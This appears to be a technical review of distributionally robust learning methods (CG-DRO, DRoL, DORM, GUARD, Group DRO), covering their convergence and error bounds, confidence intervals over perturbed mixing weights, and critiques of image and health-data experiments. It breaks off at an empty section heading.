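The *duality gap* is the worst-case loss of the current classifier minus the lowest loss that any linear classifier could have under the current weights. A small gap proves that the classifier is nearly optimal. *Convex Optimization* (2014) shows that after $T$ iterations the gap is at most a constant divided by $T$, compared with a constant divided by $\sqrt T$ for the method without the trial step. Making the guaranteed gap ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as many iterations, rather than a hundred times as many. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *Convergence Rate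 of $\mathcal{O}(1/k)$ for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods*, prove the faster rate for unconstrained problems, both for the version with two gradients per iteration and for the version with one. The guarantee applies to the average of the trial points, and *StablePCA* (2025) explains that averaging gives stability when the gradients rotate around the saddle point.

Guo and colleagues also tried the single-step method of Sagawa and colleagues on the Group DRO objective. It was often unstable and did not fully converge within the iteration limit, even after extensive tuning.

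### How fast the estimation error shrinks

More iterations bring us closer to $\hat\theta$, the solution of the estimated problem. The distance between $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$, the solution we would get if we knew every $\mu_k$ and $S$ exactly, depends on the data, not on the number of iterations.

Each $\hat\mu_k$ has an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, which can change a classifier's worst-case loss by an amount of the same order. Near its minimum, the worst-case loss rises at least in proportion to the squared distance from $\theta^*$. An error of size $e$ in the loss can therefore move the minimum by a distance of order $\sqrt e$, which suggests

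$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_2\ \lesssim\ (d/n)^{1/4}.$$

Under this bound, the first that Guo and colleagues prove, halving the error requires 16 times as many labelled cases. They attribute the slow rate to the objective being linear in $\beta$. Several mixing vectors may be worst at once, and a tiny error in $\hat\mu_k$ can then change the worst $\beta$ greatly.

To improve the bound, they replace $S$ by a quadratic function that matches its value, slope and curvature at $\hat\theta$. Let $U$ be the matrix with columns $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $S$ at $\hat\theta$. For a given $\beta$, the best classifier in the quadratic problem is

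$$\theta(\beta)=\hat\theta-H^{-1}\big(U\beta+\nabla S(\hat\theta)\big).$$

Substituting this into the objective leaves a quadratic function of $\beta$ alone. If the vectors $\mu_k$ are linearly independent, this function has a single, curved peak, and an error in $\hat\mu_k$ moves the peak only in proportion to its size. The approximation itself costs little. Its effect on the solution is of the order of $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2$, which by the first bound is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Together these steps give, with high probability,

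$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_2\ \le\ C\Big(1+\frac1{\sigma^2}\Big)\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of $U$, the length of the shortest vector $Uv$ for any $v$ of length 1. Halving the error now takes only four times as many cases.

The factor $1/\sigma^2$ grows as the sources become more alike. With two sources, $\sigma$ is at most $\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2/\sqrt2$, so it is zero if the sources are identical. It is also zero if one hospital's $\mu_k$ is the average of two others', even if all three differ. The same is true whenever there are more sources than coefficients. Random subsamples of one dataset are close to identical sources.

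For such sources, the bound overstates the classifier's error. The classifier depends on the weights only through $U\beta$, which is the same for every $\beta$ if all the $\mu_k$ are equal. Sampling noise then determines the estimated weights, but the error of $\hat\theta$ is still of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. So we should not interpret the weights when the sources are nearly identical, although the classifier may be quite precise.

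The theory also requires far more unlabelled target cases than labelled source cases, so that errors in $S$ are negligible. Formally, $N$ must be much larger than $n\log N$. If the smallest source hospital has 5,000 labelled admissions and the target has 50,000 unlabelled ones, $n\log N$ is about 54,000, so even ten times as many unlabelled cases as labelled ones would not meet the condition taken literally. Kim and colleagues design their method for the opposite situation, in which target inputs are scarce. $n$ must also be much larger than $d^3$, which is more than eight billion for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50.

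These conditions may be stricter than necessary. Guo and colleagues measured the error with 200 to 2,000 labelled cases per source and 10,000 target inputs, averaging over 500 runs. One setting had two sources, 20 inputs and logistic conditionals. The other had four sources, five inputs, four labels and strongly nonlinear conditionals, which they estimated with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The error fell as $1/\sqrt n$ in both settings, even though in the first $d^3$ is 8,000, larger than any source they tried, and at 2,000 cases $n\log N$ is about 18,400, more than the number of target inputs.

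### When the estimate is not normal

We cannot tell from the rate how far off a particular coefficient may be. For that, we usually use a *95% confidence interval*, a range that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The interval normally extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. This works if the estimates follow a normal distribution around the true value, but in CG-DRO they may not.

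Guo and colleagues show this by repeating a small simulation 500 times in each of three settings. Each source had 400 labelled cases, and there were 4,000 target inputs. The table gives the coefficients that generated the labels and describes how the estimates behaved.

| Setting | True coefficients | Estimated weight on source 1 | Estimated first coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source dominates | (6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, …) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, …) | Mostly near 0 | Biased and not normal |
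| Nearly identical sources | (1, 1, 0, 0) plus small random differences | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Not normal |
| Clearly different sources | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, …) and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, …) | Around 0.5, by symmetry | Normal |

(The main text describes the simulation as having two sources and 20 inputs. The supplement gives the nearly identical case four sources and four inputs.)

In the first setting, source 2 has the less predictable labels, so almost all the weight goes to it, as expected from the entropy result. The weight on source 1 cannot fall below zero. Suppose that without this limit, estimates of this weight would vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the limit, half are exactly 0 and the rest are positive, so their average is 0.04. This makes the distribution of the coefficients lopsided too. More data do not solve the problem, because the bias shrinks only as fast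 as the standard deviation.

In the second setting, the worst-case loss barely depends on the weights, so small errors in $\hat\mu_k$ can change the weights to almost any value. The coefficient estimates then mix results from many different weights.

### A confidence interval from many plausible weights

If we knew the worst weights $\beta^*$, the problem would be an ordinary one. We would minimise a single convex function, and the estimated coefficients would be approximately normal. Guo and colleagues therefore try many plausible weights:

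1. Draw a perturbed version of every $\hat\mu_k$ from a normal distribution that reflects its sampling error. Repeat this $M$ times, typically 500.
2. Discard any draw with an entry too far from its estimate. With two sources and 20 inputs, the limit is about 3.8 standard errors if we reserve a 1% chance of error for this step.
3. For each remaining draw, find the worst weights in the quadratic problem.
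4. With those weights and the original $\hat\mu_k$, refit the classifier and compute an ordinary interval for the coefficient. For 95% coverage overall, each of these is a 96% interval, because the second step has used up 1%.
5. Take the union of all the intervals.

According to the theory, with enough draws, at least one comes so close to the true $\mu_k$ that its weights nearly equal $\beta^*$, and its interval then has the right coverage. We don't know which interval this is, but the union of all the intervals contains it. The machine-learning models don't need refitting, so the procedure takes about 20 seconds for four sources and 500 draws.

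In theory, "enough draws" can mean a very large number. The best draw gets closer only at the rate $(\log n/M)^{1/m}$, where $m$ is the total number of entries in all the $\mu_k$. With two sources and 20 inputs, $m$ is 40, and halving the distance would take $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, times as many draws. The theorem therefore does not justify using 500. Even so, 500 draws can be enough, probably because $\beta$ is a single number when there are two sources, and the draws cover its plausible range densely even though they cannot cover 40 dimensions.

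The evidence for 500 draws comes from simulations. In one series with two sources, Guo and colleagues raised a single coefficient of source 1 from 0.5 to 4.5, which pushes the weights towards the boundary. In another, with four sources and four labels, they varied how much the sources differ. They compared three main kinds of interval:

| Interval | As the weights approach the boundary | When sources are nearly identical |
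|---|---|---|
| Normal, with the true standard error | Coverage falls below 95% | Below 95% |
| Bootstrap | Theory predicts failure | Below 95% |
| Union over perturbed weights | About 95% or more | About 95% or more |

The normal interval failed even though it used the true standard error, which the researchers could compute only by simulating the study 500 times. The *bootstrap* repeats the whole analysis on cases redrawn from the data. Its coverage and the normal interval's both improved as the sources became more different. The union was about as long as an ideal interval that uses the true coefficient. It also kept its coverage in a harder, nonlinear simulation with XGBoost, where the bootstrap would have taken too long to run. Increasing the draws from 300 to 500 raised the coverage and made the intervals moderately longer.

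The test with nearly identical sources is especially useful because these sources are much more alike than the coverage theorem allows. The good result fits the earlier observation that errors in the weights do little harm when the sources barely differ.

These intervals describe the coefficients of the robust classifier, not its accuracy on the target. A coefficient whose interval excludes zero doesn't always have a consistent effect across populations, though Guo and colleagues suggest that it is likely to. The same limitation applies to maximin effects in regression. Suppose the target has two independent standard normal inputs, and the sources follow logistic models with coefficients $(6,-0.5)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$. The second source's model has a loss of about 0.58 on the first source's labels and 0.64 on the second's, so it is also the robust classifier. With enough data, the interval for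 the second input's coefficient will exclude zero and lie around 0.5, although that input has the opposite effect in the first source.

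## Narrowing the set with knowledge of the target

More data make the robust classifier's coefficients more precise, but the classifier stays just as conservative as long as the set is the full simplex. To make it less conservative, we need some knowledge of the target's mixing vector. The most direct evidence is a few labelled target cases.

### Weights learned from a few labels

Wang and colleagues use such labels to choose the centre of a restricted set. They fit a model $\hat f_k$ to each source, then find the weighted average of these models that best predicts the $N_0$ labelled target cases:

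$$\bar\beta=\arg\min_{\beta\in\Delta}\ \frac1{N_0}\sum_{i=1}^{N_0}\Big[y_i-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\hat f_k(x_i)\Big]^2.$$

DRoL then picks the mixture nearest to zero within a ball of radius $\varepsilon_2$ around $\bar\beta$. With four sources, there are only three free mixture weights, and estimating them takes far fewer labeled cases than fitting a new model to the target.

They tested this in a simulation with four sources, five input variables and nonlinear source models. The target's mean label was a mixture of the sources' means with weights (0.6, 0.133, 0.133, 0.133). They used 20,000 unlabelled target inputs, 20, 50 or 100 labelled target cases, and radii from 0 to 0.9. (The text gives 1,000 labelled cases per source, but the caption to the results gives 2,000.)

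Averaged over 200 runs, DRoL explained more variance in the target with sets centred on the learned weights than with the full simplex, for every number of labels and every radius. This includes a radius of zero, where the method uses the learned weights without guarding against a worst case, so the gain comes from knowing the weights. With 20 or 50 labels, a model trained on the target labels alone did much worse than DRoL. With 100 labels, it beat DRoL with the full simplex but not DRoL with the learned weights.

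The researchers also tried a set centred on uniform weights, which are 0.40 away from the true ones. With a small radius, this set did worse than the full simplex, but it improved as the radius grew. A set with the wrong centre does not always do worse than the full simplex. For a given target, the model whose predictions are closer to the target's mean label explains more variance, and the mixture nearest to zero may be further from that mean than the uniform mixture is. The researchers used the same draw of source models in all 200 runs, so another draw might have reversed the ranking of the small set and the full simplex.

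For a classifier, we can learn the centre by maximising the likelihood of the target labels,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N_0}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\,\hat p_k(y_i\mid x_i),$$

which is concave in $\beta$ and therefore easy to solve. However, a label with two values says less about the weights than a number does. Take the two hospitals where patients with a severe test result die 10% and 40% of the time, and suppose the target is an equal mixture. With 20 labelled target patients who have that result, the standard error of the estimated weight is 0.32, so the labels barely narrow the range from 0 to 1. With 100 patients it is 0.14, and a radius of about 0.4 covers two standard errors. The radius is now a margin for sampling error, which it could not be without labels, and it shrinks as we collect more of them.

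### Air pollution in Beijing

Wang and colleagues also tested DRoL on measurements of PM2.5, the fine particles in polluted air, from 12 monitoring sites in Beijing between 2013 and 2016. They predicted the PM2.5 concentration from temperature, pressure, dew point, precipitation and wind. Five sites served as sources and the other seven as targets. For each season of each year, they trained models and recorded the lowest explained variance among the target sites.

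DRoL with the full simplex had the best result in 15 of the 16 seasons and came slightly behind Group DRO in the other, winter 2015. Training on the pooled data usually did worst, with or without reweighting the sources to resemble the target's inputs. These results are better evidence than a worst case over the conditional set, because the scores were computed from real labels at sites that need not be mixtures of the sources. The comparison with Group DRO is less direct, because the researchers used neural networks for Group DRO and boosted decision trees for the other methods.

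To test whether prior knowledge helps, the researchers labelled 5% of the summer data (about 100 cases) from one target site, Nongzhanguan. Weights learned from these labels did better than the full simplex. A set centred on uniform weights did better in some years and worse in others. A model trained only on the labelled cases did worst, although in the simulation 100 labels had been enough for such a model to beat the full simplex. The researchers repeated the analysis on 200 random subsamples, each with 90% of the data. Any two of these share about 90% of their cases, so the variation between them understates how much the results would vary in new summers.

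### A best guess from unlabelled inputs

If the target is made up of whole source populations, its unlabelled inputs can also reveal the proportions $\lambda_k$. DORM, the method of Zhan and colleagues, uses them to build a best guess of the target's conditional distribution. It first trains classifiers to tell each source's inputs from a common reference sample, which gives the source densities up to a shared factor. It then finds the proportions $\hat\lambda$ that make the target's inputs most likely, and computes from them the input-dependent weights $\hat w_k(x)$ described earlier. The ambiguity set surrounds this guess:

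$$(1-s)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat w_k(x)\,p_k(y\mid x)\;+\;s\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\,p_k(y\mid x),\qquad \beta\in\Delta,\quad 0\le s\le s_{\max}.$$

The second player may replace a share $s$ of the guess with any constant-weight mixture. With $s_{\max}=0$ we trust the guess completely, and with $s_{\max}=1$ the set also contains the whole conditional set.

This solves the problem in the earlier example, where source A always has label 1 and source B always has label 0. There, constant weights gave no way to distinguish a classifier with a target error of 0.2 from one with a target error of 0.8. DORM uses the target's inputs to recover the correct probabilities of label 1, which are 0.8 at $x=1$ and 0.2 at $x=0$. The worse classifier now has a worst-case error of 0.8 for any $s_{\max}$, because the set always contains the guess. The better classifier has a worst-case error of $0.2+0.3\,s_{\max}$, which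 is at most 0.5.

Zhan and colleagues developed DORM for linear regression with explained variance, where the solution is again a weighted average of models, and left other models to future work. But the set can also be used for classifiers, because it consists of mixtures of $K+1$ conditional distributions, with the guess as an extra source whose weight is at least $1-s_{\max}$. Under cross-entropy, an unrestricted robust classifier therefore still predicts the mixture with the highest entropy. The table shows its predictions in the example and its loss on two possible targets with the same inputs: the joint mixture that DORM assumes and a mixture with constant weights of one half.

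| $s_{\max}$ | Predicted probability of label 1 at $x=1$ and $x=0$ | Loss if the target is the joint mixture | Loss if the weights are constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.916 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 and 0.23 | 0.503 | 0.866 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.555 | 0.740 |
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

A little caution costs almost nothing when the guess is right, but it also removes little of the damage when the guess is wrong.

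### What the guess assumes

DORM assumes that the target's inputs are a mixture of the sources' inputs, and that cases from each source in the mixture have the same relationship between inputs and labels as at that source. A hospital whose patients are older than those at any source violates the first assumption. We can probably detect a serious failure of this kind, since we observe the inputs of every population. If a classifier can tell the target's inputs from source inputs drawn in the estimated proportions, the mixture is wrong. Zhan and colleagues write that their data cannot reveal such a failure, which seems too pessimistic. We cannot check the second assumption without target labels, as the last two columns of the table show. DORM also works less well when two sources have nearly the same inputs but different labels, because the proportions are then hard to estimate.

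When the input mixture does hold, it makes the correction for differing inputs more stable. In CG-DRO, a source case counts in proportion to the density ratio $\omega_k(x)$, which can be very large. In DORM's correction of the guess, it counts in proportion to

$$w_k(x)\,\omega_k(x)=\frac{\lambda_k\,p_k(x)}{q(x)}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p_k(x)}=\lambda_k,$$

so no case gets an extreme weight. A simulation by Zhan and colleagues likewise found DORM less sensitive to weak overlap than ordinary reweighting.

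Their main simulations used five sources, each with 2,000 cases, 500 of them labelled, and a target with 2,000 inputs. They used 20 target labels to choose $s_{\max}$. When the true departure from the guess was 0.2, more than 80% of the chosen values lay between 0.1 and 0.3. In one setting, the target's inputs came equally from two of the sources. With a departure of 0.35, DORM's worst-case squared error was 17% lower than that of the full simplex and 30% lower than that of a constant-weight average using the estimated proportions. With a departure of 0.2 or less, the constant-weight average did almost as well as DORM, so most of the benefit came from knowing the proportions rather than from letting the weights vary with the input.

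Zhan and colleagues predicted the size of HDL particles, which carry cholesterol in the blood, from 27 genetic variants. The sources were women and men from three racial groups, and the targets were groups recorded as mixed, other or unknown. With 50 labels per target, DORM explained 3.1% of the variance in UK Biobank and 2.0% in a Boston hospital system, compared with 0.5% and 0.2% using the full simplex. Several competing methods did worse than predicting a constant.

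These targets may not meet the assumption. A group is a joint mixture if half its people have only European ancestry and half have only Asian ancestry, but not if each person has one European and one Asian parent, because then nobody in the group could have come from either source.

### A target that may change again

Sometimes we have some target labels now but expect the target to change later. For example, a hospital may want to update its model with a few recent outcomes, without having to repeat this every year. *Guided Uncertainty-Aware Robust Domain Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and Cai, 2026) proposes a regression method for this problem, called GUARD.

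If we add the current target to the sources, allow every mixture of the $K+1$ populations, and measure each model's loss relative to the best model for the current target, the solution is that best model. The sources have no influence, however much they differ. The current target's model has zero relative loss on every distribution, by definition. Any other model has a positive relative loss on the current target, and the second player can choose that target by giving it all the weight. This argument holds for any loss, including cross-entropy.

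This would be harmless if we knew the current target's best model, but a hundred labels give only a noisy estimate of it. GUARD therefore also considers how precisely we can estimate each population's model. Number the current target 0, and let $\theta_k$ be the coefficients of the best linear model for the target's inputs with population $k$'s labels. GUARD predicts with $\sum_k\beta_k\theta_k$, where the weights solve

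$$\min_{\beta\in\Delta}\ \beta^\top V\beta\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{X\sim q}\Big[\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\beta_k\,\theta_k^\top X-\theta_0^\top X\Big)^2\Big].$$

The term $\beta^\top V\beta$ is the expected squared error in the predictions from estimating the coefficients. Populations with few labels, noisy labels, or inputs unlike the target's add more to this error. The other term measures how far the mixture's predictions are from those of the current target's model, and $\lambda$ (here a penalty, not a proportion) sets the balance between the two terms.

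With one source, the weight on that source is

$$\beta_1=\frac{v_0}{v_0+v_1+\lambda d^2},$$

where $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the estimation errors of the target's and the source's models and $d^2$ is the average squared difference between their predictions. Suppose $v_0=0.1$, $v_1=0.005$ and $\lambda=1$. If the two models are the same, the source gets a weight of 0.95. If $d^2$ is 0.1, the weight is 0.49, and if it is 0.9, the weight is 0.10. In practice we have to estimate $d^2$ too. Even if the models are the same, the squared difference between independent estimates of them averages 0.105, which would lower the weight from 0.95 to about 0.48. Xiong and colleagues choose $\lambda$ with Mallows' $C_p$, a standard estimate of prediction error.

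In the game, GUARD subtracts a penalty from the second player's gain when that player chooses a mixture that is hard to estimate. The current target is often such a mixture because it has few labels, so the solution can move towards the sources. With the penalty, the objective is also no longer an upper bound on the loss over future mixtures, so the evidence that GUARD is robust to later change is mainly experimental.

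In a simulation with 200 target labels and five sources of 2,000 labels each, GUARD's squared estimation error was 0.017, compared with 0.038 for the full simplex and 0.16 for a model trained on the target labels alone. Its error remained the lowest as the future target moved in random directions. In another simulation, with nine useful sources and one that moved steadily away from the target, GUARD's error rose only from 0.0007 to 0.0013, which suggests that a single bad source does little harm.

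The researchers then predicted the severity of rheumatoid arthritis six months ahead from electronic health records. They treated each year from 2012 to 2017 in turn as the target, with 100 labels, and used the preceding years as sources. The table shows results for models updated in 2012. Excess error is a model's squared error minus that of a linear model fitted to the test year.

| Method | Excess error in 2012 | Excess error in 2020 |
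|---|---|---|
| GUARD | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Mixing weights learned from target labels | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| All data pooled | 0.022 | 0.191 |
| Target labels only | 0.070 | 0.523 |

The target-only model had to estimate 33 coefficients from 100 labels, so its poor result is no surprise. The comparison with learned mixing weights is more informative, because that method also combines the target with the sources. It was slightly better at first and had lost its lead by 2014. Averaged over the target years, GUARD's excess error rose by 16% over six years, and that of the learned weights by 130%. (Only the models from 2012 to 2014 could be tested six years later, so the two ends of this comparison cover different years.)

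The study includes one classification measure, the AUC for predicting whether a patient's disease activity would be low. GUARD had the highest AUC at every horizon except six years, where the original model did better. But these AUCs come from ranking patients by a regression prediction, so they do not test GUARD with a classification loss.

GUARD's formula relies on averaging linear models, so it does not apply to linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy. CG-DRO has no explicit solution for the same reason. Xiong and colleagues suggest either using a quadratic approximation around the current target's model or solving the CG-DRO problem directly. GUARD's set also holds the target's input distribution fixed, so it does not cover later changes in the patient population.

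### From excess risk on a mixture to excess risk on the target

In *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, Chen and Feng (2026) determine whether a classifier that is nearly optimal on the mixture it was trained on is also nearly optimal on the target. They consider two labels and a mixture that gives weight $1-u$ to the target's joint distribution and $u$ to one source's. They measure *excess risk*, the risk above that of the best classifier, with the hinge loss used in support vector machines.

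Let $m(x)$ be the probability of label 1 minus the probability of the other label. At each input, compare the mixture's preference for a label with the target's:

$$Q(x)=(1-u)+u\,\frac{p_S(x)\,m_S(x)}{p_T(x)\,m_T(x)},$$

where $S$ stands for the source and $T$ for the target. Where $Q(x)$ is positive, both prefer the same label, and a mistake that adds one unit of excess risk on the mixture adds $1/Q(x)$ units on the target. Where it is negative, the mixture prefers the wrong label, so even a perfect classifier for the mixture makes mistakes on the target there.

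Chen and Feng use this to compute the largest excess risk on the target that is compatible with a given excess risk on the mixture. The worst classifier makes all the mistakes that add no excess risk on the mixture, then makes more where $Q(x)$ is smallest until it reaches the given excess risk. Some classifier attains the resulting bound, so excess risk on the mixture alone cannot give a tighter one.

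In one of their examples, the source and the target have the same inputs and equal weight. If the source's $m_S(x)$ is three times the target's, $Q=2$ everywhere. If it is $-1/2$ times the target's, $Q=1/4$. In both cases, the correct label is more likely under the mixture at every input, but an excess risk of 0.05 on the mixture guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.025 on the target in the first case and at most 0.20 in the second.

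Cross-entropy favours high-entropy mixtures, but a small excess risk on these mixtures is generally the least informative about a target with more predictable labels. The equal constant-weight mixture of sources A and B is an extreme case, because every classifier has zero excess error on it, whatever its error on the target.

Chen and Feng also show how far source data can replace target labels when both populations have linear boundaries of a certain form. Suppose the source's coefficient vector equals the target's plus a perpendicular vector of unknown direction, at most a tenth as long. Up to constant factors, 100 source labels then help about as much as 50 target labels. Even unlimited source labels help only about as much as 100 target labels, because they determine the source's boundary exactly but not how it differs from the target's.

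## What the classification experiments show

Kim and colleagues tested their method on six image tasks, and it raised accuracy on the target considerably on most of them. But none of the six tasks changes the proportions of subpopulations that the labelled data contain, so the results provide little evidence about the kind of protection that motivates the method.

### Digits

Three of the tasks use the digit collections MNIST, USPS and Street View house numbers, with one as the labelled source and another as the target. Kim and colleagues gave each method 100 or 10 unlabelled target images per class. They built the conditional distributions of the ten pseudo-sources with plain logistic regressions, CDAN or STAR. They tried 30 combinations of radii and kept the one with the highest accuracy on ten labelled target images per class. They used the same labelled images to tune the competing methods.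 For the last row of the table, they held out each pseudo-source in turn instead of using labelled target images.

| Accuracy (%) with 100 / 10 unlabelled images per class | House numbers to MNIST | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only training | 59.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Best of seven adaptation methods | 83.3 / 66.8 | 91.1 / 85.4 | 96.1 / 87.0 |
| STAR alone | 76.4 / 66.8 | 90.3 / 81.3 | 94.5 / 85.2 |
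| Robust method, plain regressions | 92.0 / 87.0 | 92.1 / 87.1 | 90.3 / 86.4 |
| Robust method with STAR | 94.4 / 91.3 | 95.6 / 91.2 | 97.3 / 93.0 |
| Robust method with STAR, no target labels | 92.9 / 85.1 | 93.6 / 90.5 | 96.6 / 87.6 |

The plain version makes a large gain only on the first task, where it beats the best competitor by 20 points when target images are scarce. On the second task, it leads by less than two points. On the third, with 100 images per class, it reaches 90.3% and three competitors do better. The best of them is MCD (96.1%), which trains two classifiers and adjusts the features until their predictions agree on the target. The abstract's phrase "consistently outperforms strong baselines" is therefore true only of the version with STAR. The most convincing result in the table is that this version improves on STAR alone in every column, by 3 to 25 points.

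The labelled target images have a limited effect on the results. When there are only ten unlabelled images per class, the labelled set is just as large, and in practice we would want to train on it. But without it, the STAR version loses at most about six points and still beats all seven competing methods in every column, although its lead on the third task shrinks to about half a point.

These tasks change only how the digits look. The unlabelled target images contain every digit equally often, so the weights have no new mix of populations to represent.

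It is also unclear why the plain version works so well. It learns from soft labels that ten regressions produce, using features of a network trained on the source. On MNIST, the network trained on house numbers has an accuracy of 59.6%, while the new classifier reaches 92.0%. Either the average of the ten regressions is far more accurate than the network, or the new classifier corrects many of the labels it learns from. A smooth classifier could correct wrong labels if they are scattered among similar images with correct ones, because it would follow the majority. The accuracy of the soft labels would help to distinguish these explanations, but Kim and colleagues do not report it.

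### Sensitivity to the radii

Kim and colleagues plotted accuracy against both radii for two of the digit settings. With MNIST as the source and 100 USPS images per class, accuracy stayed high when $\varepsilon_1$ was 0.2 or 0.4 and $\varepsilon_2$ was at least 0.2. With USPS as the source and only 10 MNIST images per class, accuracy changed sharply with $\varepsilon_1$, especially at 0.6 and above, but little with $\varepsilon_2$.

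They attribute the second pattern to the scarcity of target images, which makes the inputs more uncertain. That is plausible, but the subsampling arithmetic suggests that the pseudo-sources hardly differ, and in that case we would also expect accuracy to be flat in $\varepsilon_2$. The plots cover only digits, so for the other three benchmarks we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from the mixture and how much from moving the features.

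### Three targets with one class each

The remaining benchmarks contain misleading cues. In Waterbirds the cue is the background, and in CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, it is gender. The third, Colored MNIST, has two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, and a colour that usually goes with one of them. As Jo and colleagues describe it, a quarter of its labels are deliberately wrong. (Kim and colleagues describe the classes as the digits 0 and 1. But MNIST has only about 7,000 images of each digit, and their target has 8,966 test images with label 0.)

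Each benchmark has four groups, one for each combination of label and cue. Kim and colleagues merged three of them into the source and used the rarest as the target. The targets were waterbirds on land, blond men, and green images with label 0.

| Accuracy on the target group (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only training | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
| Best adaptation method without group labels | 59.0 | 31.8 | 4.4 |
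| Group DRO on the source groups | 61.4 | 63.0 | 3.4 |
| Robust method, plain regressions | 87.3 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| Robust method, no target labels | 83.3 | 76.0 | 4.9 |
| Always predicting the target's class | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last row is the main problem. By design, every target image is labeled waterbird, so a classifier that calls every bird a waterbird scores 100%. Kim and colleagues do not report accuracy on the other three groups, and the gain on waterbirds may have come with lower accuracy on landbirds.

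The classifier trains only on target images, all of which show waterbirds. Suppose the soft labels give three of these images waterbird probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90. A classifier that reproduces these labels gets only one image right, while one that smooths them to their average, 0.60, gets all three right. As we saw, moving the features during training encourages such smoothing. In a target with both kinds of birds, it could make the classifier label landbirds as waterbirds. We don't know whether this happened, but the accuracy on landbirds photographed on land would show this.

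Selecting the radii on labelled target images adds to the problem. With ten images per class and only one class, the validation set is presumably ten images with the same label, which favours settings that make the classifier predict that label most often. Still, most of the improvement remains when the radii are selected without target labels. The score is then 35 points above source-only training on Waterbirds and 40 points above it on CelebA.

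The design also puts several competing methods at a disadvantage. Methods such as CDAN are designed to align the target's features with the source's. Only 22% of the source birds are waterbirds, so if the features matched perfectly, the classifier would label 22% of the target birds as waterbirds, however well it recognised birds in the source. In CelebA the corresponding figure is 14%. Kim and colleagues attribute the poor results to the misleading cues, but the difference in class proportions would be enough to hurt the methods' performance on its own.

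On Colored MNIST, the method scores 7.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier that used only the shape of the digit would score about 75%, since a quarter of the labels are wrong. The method fails because, with the target group removed, every green image left in the source has label 1, so colour predicts the label of a green image perfectly and shape does not. The same is true in every subsample and every mixture of subsamples. In Waterbirds and CelebA, by contrast, a classifier that recognises the bird or the hair colour also fits the source, so the fitted models can extrapolate correctly. Their success depends on which of two rules they learn from the source, and taking the worst case over mixing vectors does not obviously favour the right one.

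Kim and colleagues also report 90.6%, 89.3% and 73.1% for a version of Group DRO that trains on labelled examples from all four groups. These figures exactly match the worst-group scores reported by Jo and colleagues. If these are the same results, Group DRO reached at least 90.6% on every group of Waterbirds, a much stronger result than 87.3% on one group, though it also had labels that the robust method lacked. The two papers also give different sizes for the CelebA test group, with 642 blond men in one and 180 in the other.

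All six tasks start from a single source dataset, so the experiments don't test the case the method is named for, which is several real sources with different conditional distributions. The digit collections would have allowed a simple test, with two as sources and the third as the target. The experiments also don't compare the method with CG-DRO, the closest method for classification.

### Balanced data as a competitor to Group DRO

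The original Group DRO experiments show that ERM alone is a weak baseline. Sagawa and colleagues compared Group DRO with ERM and with drawing training examples from each group equally often. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for equal sampling and 91.4% for Group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Equal sampling alone achieved more than 85% of Group DRO's improvement over ERM on both datasets. In the notation used here, equal sampling fixes $\beta$ at the uniform vector, with no second player.

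Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tuning every method with the same effort. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. They also tested *subsampling*, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. Besides the two image datasets, they used CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

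| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 | 67.6 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 69.9 | 78.0 |

On the first three datasets, the differences between the two balancing methods and Group DRO were not statistically significant. Subsampling Waterbirds leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images, but these were enough for comparable results. Subsampling also took 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for Group DRO, and depended much less on regularisation.

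MultiNLI is the exception, where the misleading cue is a negation word such as "never" that appears in only about 7% of the examples. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing discards too much other information to remove a minor cue, while Group DRO can adjust the weights more gently. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) likewise describes resampling as simple and effective, but cites earlier work in which equal groups were not the best choice.

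Every method in the table used group labels to select its settings. When Idrissi and colleagues instead selected settings by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for Group DRO, averaged over the four datasets. How we choose settings can thus matter as much as the training objective, which is directly relevant to the experiments of Kim and colleagues.

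Group DRO can still be far better than ordinary training (ERM). *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tests both on predicting high incomes, with equal numbers of people at each level of education in the training data but not in the test data. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, 56% for Group DRO, and near zero for robust training over a ball of distributions. The comparison did not include training on balanced data, so we do not know how much of the gain required optimizing for the worst case.

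### When the groups themselves change

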